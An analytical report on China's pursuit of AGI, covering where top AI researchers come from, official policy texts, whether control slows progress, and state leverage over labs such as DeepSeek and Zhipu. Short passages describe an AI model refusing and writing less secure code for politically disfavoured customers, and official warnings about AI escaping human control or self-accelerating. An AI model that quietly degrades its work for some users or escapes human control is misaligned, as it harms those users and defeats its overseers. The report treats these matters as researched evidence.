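| Yao Shunyu | China | United States (Princeton) | Tencent, China |

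All four earned their doctorates at American universities, and three earned their first degrees at Chinese ones. Two work for employers in China, one in the United States and one in Switzerland.

The same thing happens on a much larger scale. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that studied China's economy, looked at researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) used the 2022 conference and defined a researcher's country of origin as the country of their first degree. It treated researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top fifth of the field, and those whose papers were chosen for talks as roughly the top 2 per cent.

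| Group and criterion, 2022 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth, by country of first degree | 18% | 47% |
| Top fifth, by country of work | 42% | 28% |
| Top 2 per cent, by country of first degree | 28% | 26% |
| Top 2 per cent, by country of work | 57% | 12% |

Counted by origin, China is well ahead in the larger group of researchers and about level in the smaller one, but it is behind in both when they are counted by where they work. The table can therefore be used to argue that China leads in AI talent (first row) or that it trails (last row). Yu's more recent figure, that half of the top researchers in 2025 were born in China, counts by origin like the first row, so it does not show that they work there.

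These data are old, and they may miss the people who matter most for AGI, because leading companies now publish less of their best work. Later evidence suggests that few Chinese researchers abroad have left, but that China has become less dependent on their return. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, found that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. Goertzel argued in 2009 that China's prospects depended on attracting foreign research leaders, but DeepSeek got close to the frontier largely without them.

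Place of work is the most useful of these criteria for judging who will influence AGI. An employer decides what a researcher works on and which computers they can use, and the local government can regulate the employer or, in China's case, limit the researcher's travel. Origin is a better guide to who might move next. Neither helps much in predicting where a researcher's published ideas will be used.

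### How much the independent projects have mattered

OpenCog, SingularityNET and NARS have had little direct effect on frontier systems, which come from deep learning. No leading lab is known to have built a frontier system on the Atomspace or on Wang's logic. Some recent agents resemble parts of Goertzel's design because they store memories, write programs and combine several tools. But their developers added these features by extending language models, and the resemblance is not evidence that they borrowed from Goertzel.

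The projects have had more effect through their people and the term "AGI". Shane Legg worked for Goertzel before co-founding DeepMind. Goertzel, Wang and Stan Franklin edited the proceedings of the first AGI conference in 2008, when few academics wanted to be associated with the subject. Laboratories in both countries now use the term, which this small group popularised. Sharing a term probably made it easier for ambitious researchers to find one another, although DeepMind and OpenAI would surely have pursued general AI under another name.

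Goertzel thinks it is too early to judge, because he doesn't see language models as the route to AGI. He accepts that predicting the next word could lead to general intelligence with unlimited resources, but not with the resources people have. He says an AGI needs a structured memory that lasts from one task to the next, the ability to inspect its own reasoning, and a sense of who it is and whom it is dealing with. He thinks neural networks like those in current language models could be a key component, but not the main architecture. He argues that companies that want quick returns will not build the rest, because a design with so many parts pays off only when all of them work together.

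He also offered evidence that the language-model approach was nearing its limits. In his spring 2026 appeal, he wrote that ten times as much training compute now brought only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and cited the departure of senior researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The departures are weak evidence, because people leave such jobs for many reasons. The claim about compute has held up poorly since September, when GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems in unfamiliar environments. AGI Society notes that the model used fewer actions than the median human.

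Astra scored much higher with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Goertzel could say that this supports his argument about memory. However, he had dismissed such additions as "hacking scaffolding", and this one was enough to bring the score close to the maximum. The result does not refute him, because the adapter preserved reasoning only within a test and he wants lifelong memory. But it does suggest that language models can acquire some of the missing abilities without a new architecture.

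A reader made a similar point beneath the appeal in which Goertzel asked for reasoning machinery that can examine its intermediate steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already does this to some extent, the reader wrote, because it writes code, runs it, looks at what happened and tries again. The reader added that people also work things out on paper and have no perfect reasoning engine in their heads. Hyperon's defenders can answer that a neural network's written explanation may not match what it computed, whereas NARS or PLN can list the premises behind each conclusion. That helps when someone needs to check the reasoning, but it does not make those systems more capable.

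Goertzel thought in the spring that human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months, in 2027, but said it could easily take three or four years. If his own design reached AGI first, he would have been right about the small projects after all. That would not necessarily favour the West. Hyperon and OpenNARS are open source, so a Chinese laboratory could use them as soon as they worked. China's state-founded institutes also have far more money for alternatives to language models than Goertzel or Wang has ever had. On the evidence so far, China lost very little in 2020 by having few projects like theirs.

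## Whether the Chinese government wants AGI, and whether seeking control slows it

Goertzel thought China had no equivalent of DeepMind or OpenAI partly because "AGI scares the Chinese gov't". In his account, officials knew AGI would be hard to control and preferred narrow systems they could direct. He also suspected a trade-off between "simplistic controllability and creative general intelligence", so he thought any developer who insisted on simple controls, in China or the West, would progress more slowly.

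Officials' private fears are hard to know, but since 2017 the Chinese leadership has published a good deal about what it wants from AI.

### Official texts from 2017 to 2026

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists the goals as keeping pace with the leading countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs in theory by 2025 and becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Parts of the plan fit Goertzel's description well. The State Council wanted AI for factories, hospitals, courts and defence, required it to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and hoped to use it to detect shifts in "group cognition" early enough to keep society stable.

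But the dangers the State Council named were changes in employment, invasions of privacy, and legal and diplomatic problems, which might worry any government. It also asked for research on brain-inspired computing and combinations of people and machines whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It probably would not have asked for that research if it were frightened of general AI.

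The plan's only possible mention of AGI is a phrase in a list of research topics, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. In his Jamestown Foundation article, Johnson translates it as data-driven "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and concludes that general intelligence was already a research target. DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI data models and theories". The adjective 通用 (*tongyong*, "general" or "common") could describe either the intelligence or the models. Even if Johnson's reading is right, one phrase in a long list is weak evidence of a national goal.

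China's top leaders first used the term 通用人工智能 in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its summary of a meeting on the economy, the Politburo, a body of 24 senior officials, called for attaching importance to developing 通用人工智能, building an "innovation ecosystem" for it and preventing risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* calls this a clear shift, since earlier national plans had rarely mentioned general systems. Within weeks, Beijing's city government announced it would pool and subsidise computing power, open more data to developers and support research on other routes to general AI.

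China's national policy texts on AI in 2025 were mostly about using it. In April the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to the state media summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi Jinping called for superiority in AI and better domestic chips and software, but also for a strong focus on applications. In its "AI+" opinions that August, the State Council (2025) aimed for more than 70 per cent uptake of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These two targets measure how widely people use AI, and China could meet them with systems that fall well short of AGI, although Johnson calls the document's targets AGI-linked.

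China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 covers general AI in half a sentence, which calls for the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium thinks "explore" may mean that Beijing doubts scaling up current models is the only route to AGI.

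AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) examines all 30 mentions of AI in the plan and finds that the emphasis is on productive use. The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. This counts against Johnson's view that AGI is moving steadily towards the centre of policy. Even half a sentence in a five-year plan can matter, though. A participant in a forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that these plans usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, who then have a reason to spend money on whatever is in them.

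The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, showed little sign of alarm about AGI when it set out its approach to regulation on 3 November 2026. Zhou Yifei's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, a senior official there, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. He wanted developers to disclose risks and report incidents, but he also offered them transition periods, help with compliance, and "sandboxes" in which they could test products with more room for error. Zhu Yanran's *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* (2026) reports that Wang also said practical applications should drive technical innovation, starting with dangerous or dirty work such as mining and disaster relief.

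An essay expressing much more alarm appeared about two weeks later in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. According to the summary in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), it describes an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing AI development.

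Still, *Qiushi* was not the only official Chinese source to raise concerns about AI's dangers. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) mentions an official safety framework in which Beijing warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend".

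This history does not fit well with Goertzel's view that fear had kept China from pursuing AGI. The state helped found an institute for general AI in 2020, and the Politburo began to encourage general AI in 2023. The most explicit official warnings about losing control date from 2026, and they have not led Beijing to withdraw its support. Officials already had plenty of uses for narrow AI, so lack of interest could explain the missing lab about as well as fear. Goertzel may have heard worries in private that nobody published. His claim that officials wanted controllable tools for particular jobs has held up better than his explanation of why they wanted them.

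### What the Chinese term means

The argument that 通用人工智能 means AGI is based on the term's origin with Pei Wang and on how Chinese writers have used it since. Hannas and Chang, who consider the two terms interchangeable, told Kuo that both sides are "talking the same endgame".

But Chinese officials also use the adjective 通用 to mean only "general-purpose". In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for both general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and large models for particular industries (行业专用大模型). A general-purpose model in this sense has many uses but need not match a person at most of them. Heide notes that translators render the full term, 通用人工智能, as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context.

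Even the state press did not settle on one meaning for the term after the Politburo's meeting in 2023. According to ChinaTalk, an opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and described the former as at an early stage. In that account, the term meant a system that could do several tasks, with no suggestion that it would outthink people. *Economic Daily*, another official paper, defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is much closer to AGI.

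Readers outside government were just as divided. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* uses "AGI" and describes it as a more powerful version of current AI. On the day of the meeting, the Chinese stockbroker Zheshang Securities published *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), which defines the term as machines that think like people and can do many kinds of work. It recommends that investors look at smart cars, homes and household appliances.

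Hannas and Chang are probably right about how Chinese AI scientists use the term, but the Politburo summary's drafters may not have distinguished between the two meanings. They had just seen ChatGPT, which was already general-purpose and which many people took for a step towards AGI. The government's spending is therefore better evidence of its aims than the term is.

### AGI as a state aim, or AI for the economy

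Johnson also cites evidence beyond the term itself. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI and make disruptive breakthroughs in theory. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai announced an AGI programme with five branches, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. In late 2023 Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition with more than 120 companies, and Anhui held one with more than 300 teams.

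Shanghai's programme and the Academy's centre support Johnson better than the competitions do, because they are real commitments to research. The competitions were for applications of general AI, and Anhui offered winners subsidies if they brought their projects to the province, so they look more like ordinary industrial policy. Johnson accepts that Xi did not use the term AGI in his 2018 speech but argues that the speech presupposed the ambition to develop it. By that standard, almost any support for basic AI research would count as pursuit of AGI.

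ChinaTalk made the opposing case in a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" in early 2025, and judged the Skeptic stronger, especially on government policy. The main argument was about scale. When the industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, the projects it described were to set up data centres with only 1,024 AI chips each by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The same round covered the metaverse and humanoid robots. The Bank of China promised a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but that money was also for robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, while the backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year.

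The Believer blamed export controls for the lack of large Chinese clusters. The Skeptic replied that China had added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among many small and often underused sites. If so, a government determined to build AGI could have combined many of those chips into large clusters. This is the strongest evidence in the debate because Beijing could have done so without American permission.

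ChinaTalk said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically concentrating resources and changed their tone. By late 2026 the tone had changed somewhat, for example in the five-year plan and the *Qiushi* essay. Resources had also become more concentrated, notably at Huawei's data centre in Horinger. But that site belongs to a company, and a data centre of its size can serve ordinary customers as easily as AGI research.

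The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes from the 2026 plan that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritises spreading it through the economy. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. This compares a government with companies, and the contrast between Chinese and American companies is smaller, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also say they are working towards AGI.

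The two readings are partly compatible. The Chinese leadership funds research on general AI and now names it in its main planning document, as Johnson's reading requires. But it has not put AGI ahead of its other aims for AI, or given it the kind of concentrated effort China once gave nuclear weapons. It could do both quickly if it came to believe AGI was close.

### What control has cost so far

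Goertzel's second claim, that control slows progress, is easier to test against Chinese models than against official texts. Since March 2023, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built models that compete around the world, despite China's rules on politically sensitive content. When Baidu presented its Ernie Bot that month, observers saw censorship as an almost certain obstacle to competing with Western products, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026).

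Wide adoption of Chinese models is weak evidence of their ability, because they are also cheap. Their test scores are more informative. They trail American models mainly on long programming and hacking tasks, which have little to do with politics, so a shortage of compute seems to explain the gap better than censorship does.

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that the Chinese authorities censor, and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that the new version did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning. If the censorship had been suppressing R1's general ability, removing it should have raised those scores. But the retraining could not restore anything DeepSeek had left out of the original training data, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of those omissions.

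CrowdStrike, an American security company, did find that R1 wrote less secure code for some politically sensitive requests. In an experiment reported in November 2025, its researchers asked R1 to write programs and added irrelevant details about the customer. About 19 per cent of the programs had security flaws without such details, compared with about 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write programs for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The researchers ran the model on their own machines, so no outside filter was involved.

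CrowdStrike could not prove that political training caused the flaws, but if it did, rules about what a model may say can damage a skill unrelated to politics. The damage appeared only when requests contained certain words, so it would rarely affect ordinary users and is weak evidence of R1's general ability.

Regulation can also delay releases. ChinaTalk notes that Baidu had to wait months for permission to offer Ernie Bot to the public. Such a delay keeps a company from gaining customers and learning from them, although its researchers can keep working on the next model.

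There is also good evidence that some kinds of control make a model more useful. Early language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learned only to continue a text, so they might respond to a question with more questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained the model to give the kind of answers those people preferred. Human judges preferred a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

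Ouyang and colleagues also found an "alignment tax": the retrained models did worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of the original kind of training removed much of the loss. OpenAI later compared GPT-4 before and after similar training and found almost identical average scores on a set of exams, 73.7 and 74.0 per cent, though the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. In these cases, control reduced the models' ability only a little and made that ability much easier to use. Beijing's city government may have wanted the same benefit in 2023, when it asked for research on getting AI to follow human intentions.

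Goertzel could reply that he was writing about systems that organise themselves, and that he would not expect obedient question-answering to lead to general intelligence. So far, language models trained to follow instructions have done far better than his own freer designs, but they have also had vastly more money and compute. A fair test would give two copies of one system equal resources, keep one under tight limits, and let the other set its own intermediate goals and alter its own methods. Researchers would then compare them on work that needs new ideas, such as scientific research. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a frontier system, and running one could be dangerous.

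Even if seeking control slows AGI development, it would hold China back relative to the West only if Beijing demanded more control than the West does, or a kind that slows development more. Western companies limit their systems too, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Chinese developers must also follow political rules, but the measured burden of those rules is small.

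Limits on AI self-improvement could slow Chinese labs much more. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Beijing has started to warn about this kind of self-accelerating AI. If officials required people to approve each round of self-training, Chinese labs would work more slowly than rivals without such a rule.

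## How far the Chinese state controls its AI developers

If Beijing decided that people must approve each round of an AI system's self-training, it would have several ways to make companies comply. The state owns shares in AI companies, licenses their products, plans much of their infrastructure and buys from them. It can also stop staff, technology and companies from going abroad. It controls some of a developer's decisions much more than others.

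The evidence also varies in quality. Company registers, regulations and formal orders are public, but much of the rest comes from journalists' unnamed sources or from American politicians who want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI.

| Means | On the public record | Reported or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | State investors have registered stakes in DeepSeek | They supplied 27 per cent of its second funding round |
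| Licensing and content rules | Companies must file public-facing models before launch | The internet regulator is examining DeepSeek and Moonshot |
| Subsidised compute | The state plans data-centre hubs in western China | Subsidised compute helps leading labs to bear their losses |
| Domestic chips | Procurement rules and tax breaks favour Chinese chips | Officials informally steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia |
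| State customers | The military has sought servers that can run DeepSeek and Qwen | People linked to a military cyber unit have visited Zhipu |
| Travel | A regulation in force since September 2026 allows exit bans | Top staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval to travel |
| Foreign takeovers | Beijing ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up | It is investigating other start-ups that moved abroad |
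| Overseas release | No general restriction so far | Officials have discussed one with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai |

### DeepSeek's money, shares and votes

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund was DeepSeek's only investor until 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In June 2026 the company raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang. The "Big Fund", the state's investment fund for the chip industry, did not lead the round, despite earlier speculation that it would (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). State investors provided only 2 per cent of the money, which matches the 1 billion yuan from the national AI fund.

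The second round, in October, was very different. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, and 27 per cent of it came from the state, according to details that The Information obtained and Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed. The investors included the telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the investment banks CITIC Securities and CICC. The national AI fund put in another billion yuan.

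Across both rounds, the state's share of the money was about 19 per cent:

- First round: 2% of 50 billion = 1 billion yuan
- Second round: 27% of 105.5 billion ≈ 28.5 billion yuan
- Together: 29.5 billion ÷ 155.5 billion ≈ 19%

Simply averaging 2 and 27 would give 14.5 per cent, which is too low because the second round was twice as large as the first.

DeepSeek has not confirmed these amounts (Liu Xiaojie, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*), but the 27 per cent can be checked against company records. Nearly all the second-round investors put their money into a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, and Yang Xiaoxiao (2026) lists each investor's share of it in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. China Mobile, CITIC Securities, China Telecom and the funds linked to China Life, CICC and the state-owned chipmaker SMIC own 26.5 per cent between them. Adding the national AI fund, which invested outside the partnership,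 brings the state's share of the round to about 27 per cent, or nearer 26 without the SMIC-linked fund.

The investors who provided 19 per cent of the money received a smaller share of the company, because all the investors bought newly issued shares and the existing owners kept theirs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts DeepSeek's value after the second round at about 615.5 billion yuan, roughly four times everything it had raised. Chuanguan News's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists the five registered shareholders the company had after a change on 17 November.

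| Registered shareholder | Stake | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en partnership | 49.70% | Mostly Liang, judging by estimates of his total holding |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang in person |
| Hangzhou Chengyan partnership | 17.27% | Second-round investors |
| Hangzhou Chengli partnership | 7.04% | First-round investors |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | The central government |

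State investors own about 26.5 per cent of a partnership that owns 17.27 per cent of DeepSeek, which gives them about 4.6 per cent of the company. The national AI fund's own stake brings the total to about 5 per cent.

The outside investors have an even smaller share of the votes. Hangzhou Chengce, a firm 99 per cent owned by Liang, manages both investors' partnerships and decides how they vote, though the investors receive their part of any profit. ITHome's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) cites an estimate that Liang owns 67.42 per cent of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. His voting power is probably greater, because he also controls the outside investors' votes.

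The national AI fund may be an exception. The Information reported that every other outside investor in the first round had to invest through an entity that Liang controlled, give up its votes, and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The shareholder register is consistent with this. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported that in July the register listed the fund under its own name with about 0.28 per cent, while the other new investors held their shares through Hangzhou Chengli. But the register doesn't show voting rights, so the claim that the fund has votes still rests on The Information's report, though that report is credible.

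If the fund has only ordinary votes, its 0.39 per cent stake can't change any decision, but a private agreement could give it more power. In 2021 a state investor bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Nobody has reported a similar arrangement at DeepSeek, but the fund's small stake does not rule one out.

The terms of the second round suggest that DeepSeek was in a strong position. It vetted investors, gave them little information, and told those who asked for better terms that the terms were not negotiable. Yang reports that one state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. Beijing would surely have asked for better terms if it had ordered state money into DeepSeek to take charge of the company.

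DeepSeek may still become more dependent on the state. It doubled the size of the second round partly because Nvidia's chips were becoming more expensive. While it was raising the money, the price of a server with eight B300 chips rose from 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. American export controls thus increase a Chinese lab's need for cash, and the state owns much of the cash available in China. Liu also reports market rumors that DeepSeek plans to go public in Shanghai in 2027, which would require official approval, and that it has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new shareholders, to prepare the listing.

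### State venture capital and the case of Zhipu

DeepSeek is unusual in having had a choice of investors. In 2025, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the money committed to Chinese private equity (including venture capital), up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. Chen (2026) cites these figures, from the data company Zerone, in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. The state-affiliated share rose partly because foreign venture capital and wealthy Chinese individuals withdrew.

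National funds, city investment companies, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds all invest this money, with different aims. A national fund may aim to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology, while a city wants offices, jobs and taxes. A private manager who invests state money usually wants to sell the shares at a profit. The 90 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that a start-up will find it hard to avoid the state as an investor, but weaker evidence that Beijing directs what the start-up does.

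Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has much closer ties to the state than DeepSeek. In March 2025 alone, three cities in different provinces invested in it through companies they own: Hangzhou with 1 billion yuan, Zhuhai with 500 million and Chengdu with 300 million. Zhipu also sells to government bodies and state-owned companies. A customer can influence a developer more than a small shareholder can, because the developer loses income if it builds something the customer doesn't want. The state's influence as a customer depends on how much of Zhipu's revenue it provides.

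The three cities are separate from the central government, though, and they compete with each other, so Zhipu can turn to another if one becomes too demanding. As a listed company, it can also sell shares to the public. CyberScoop reports that DeepSeek belongs to a state-sponsored development area in Hangzhou that is meant to become a Chinese Silicon Valley. Technology companies often join such schemes for the benefits, so membership is weak evidence of state control.

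The dispute over Zhipu is mostly about its alleged military ties. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and accused it of helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees alleged that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August (ChinaTechNews, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns*, 2026). What the visitors discussed is unknown.

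The visits may mean that Zhipu works for the unit or that the unit takes part in Zhipu's decisions, but they may also have been sales meetings or demonstrations. The last known visit was in the month Zhipu released GLM-5.3, and a military cyber unit in any country would be curious about that model's hacking ability. Outsiders also can't check all the evidence, because the chairmen, both Republicans, relied partly on classified briefings (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The visits are reasonable evidence that the military is interested in Zhipu, but not that it controls what Zhipu trains.

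The chairmen also cite records in which the Chinese military asked for servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as part of a command system. The military has used Chinese models in simulated cyberattacks and for writing medical records, and has explored running several of them on isolated networks. This is better documented than the visits, but it is even weaker evidence of control, because the military can run an open-weight model without the developer's help or knowledge.

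### Licences, compute and chips

The state has a firmer hold on what companies offer the Chinese public. Besides the filing requirement, rules in force since August 2023 require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Baidu's long wait to open Ernie Bot to the public shows that officials can delay a launch. The House Select Committee on China (2025) accuses DeepSeek of manipulating information to match Party propaganda, and experiments on its R1 model show political censorship. But every Chinese developer has to follow these rules, so the censorship isn't evidence that DeepSeek has a special relationship with the Party. The rules also apply once a company has trained a model and wants to launch it.

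The Cyberspace Administration of China may be getting tougher with the leading labs. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relays a Gizmodo report that the regulator is examining DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. This is third-hand and could be wrong. If the report is right, being a national success does not protect a lab from its regulator.

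Compute is a gentler means of control, because the state offers it as a benefit. A national project called "East Data, West Computing", launched in 2022, has put clusters of data centres in provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, where land and electricity are cheap. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee say that subsidised compute and state investors are helping leading labs sustain heavy losses. Such help gives officials leverage over any lab that can't manage without it. At present, though, the scarcest thing a frontier lab needs is Nvidia's best chips, which the Chinese state can't supply.

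The Chinese state prefers companies to buy Chinese chips. Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and other domestic makers have what Yu calls a "protected runway". Procurement mandates and tax breaks guarantee them some demand, and officials informally advise state-linked clouds and data centres to move away from Nvidia. Imported chips still dominate the most demanding work. The pressure on private labs seems to have been limited so far, though state-owned data centres probably have less choice. DeepSeek raised a second round of funding because Nvidia's prices were rising, so it evidently expected to keep buying Nvidia's chips.

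### People, companies and models that might leave

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that top AI staff at private Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed government approval before going abroad. Wu's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026) explains that such limits had previously applied mainly to people in sensitive state jobs, such as managers of state-owned companies and some university researchers. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (2026) says that this is not a complete ban and that it is unclear how many families it affects.

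All of that comes from unnamed sources. Beijing has confirmed only a narrower policy. A State Council regulation that came into force on 15 September allows exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported. According to Newtalk, it applies to people who have broken rules on matters such as export control or technology transfer, so it does not obviously cover a researcher who has broken no rule. The regulation makes Bloomberg's reports more plausible, but it doesn't confirm that anyone needs permission to go on holiday.

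Travel limits make it harder for American rivals to hire researchers away from Chinese labs, and harder for those researchers to learn from colleagues abroad. The limits do not determine what those researchers work on. They may also backfire by giving young researchers with international ambitions a reason to leave before they become important enough to be restricted.

The clearest case of the state using its power is Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Manus had already moved abroad when Meta bought it for $2 billion, but in April 2026 China's planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the deal. Britain, by contrast, let Google buy DeepMind. In June, Beijing issued broad new rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times (2026), cites unnamed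 sources as saying that the authorities were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that China's commerce ministry held meetings over about a month in the early summer of 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the limits could apply to both closed and open models. One source said officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

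Nothing had been settled. Two of the sources said that any limits might apply only to future models, and neither the ministry nor the companies answered Reuters' questions. One public clue to what a restriction might look like came in May, when legal experts proposed three levels at a discussion summarised in a journal of China's supreme court. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China.

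Z.ai had taken part in the talks, yet in August it published the parameters of GLM-5.3. If any Chinese model of that summer belonged in the top level, it was probably this one, because of its hacking ability. So officials had not yet imposed on Z.ai whatever they were considering. Beijing has a reason to hesitate, because a ban would conflict with the State Council's aim of building an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

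### Whether the state could take over any lab

Some American officials and politicians say the Chinese state already commands the country's AI companies. The House chairmen write that developers "increasingly" answer to Beijing. They can cite the national intelligence law of 2017. The Federalist (2025), a conservative American magazine, quotes the Department of Homeland Security as saying that the law compels all Chinese firms to support and assist the state. On this view, Liang's voting control of DeepSeek doesn't matter, because the Party could overrule him at any time.

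The Chinese state probably has the power to make its AI developers comply. A Chinese company has little chance of defeating the central leadership in court, and the authorities demonstrated their power over companies when they stopped Ant Group's listing in 2020. There is no publicly known case of Beijing using the intelligence law to seize an AI lab's unreleased model, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the law also requires people to keep such work secret.

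In ordinary business, the Chinese state mostly sets conditions and lets AI companies compete within them, which Yu calls "managed pluralism". If officials were running DeepSeek, a state investor probably would not have missed its second funding round over the terms, and the company probably would not have spent so much on Nvidia chips while the government promotes Huawei's. The state has acted more forcefully when something valuable might leave the country, as with Manus and perhaps with the travel limits.

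A takeover would also have serious drawbacks for the state. Officials could replace Liang within a day, but a lab's value depends largely on what its researchers know and how willing they are to work hard on uncertain ideas. Exit bans can keep researchers in China without making them productive. Other founders might move abroad before they became successful, and private investors, who supplied about four-fifths of DeepSeek's money, would become more cautious.

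Beijing also has little to gain from seizing a lab that gives its models away, because the military can already download the best models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. A takeover would become more tempting if one of these labs built a much stronger model and kept it private. Even then, the state could leave the founder in charge and demand a copy or forbid foreign sales. The odds that ChinaTalk's forecasters gave for the state keeping such a model to itself are therefore not the odds of nationalisation.

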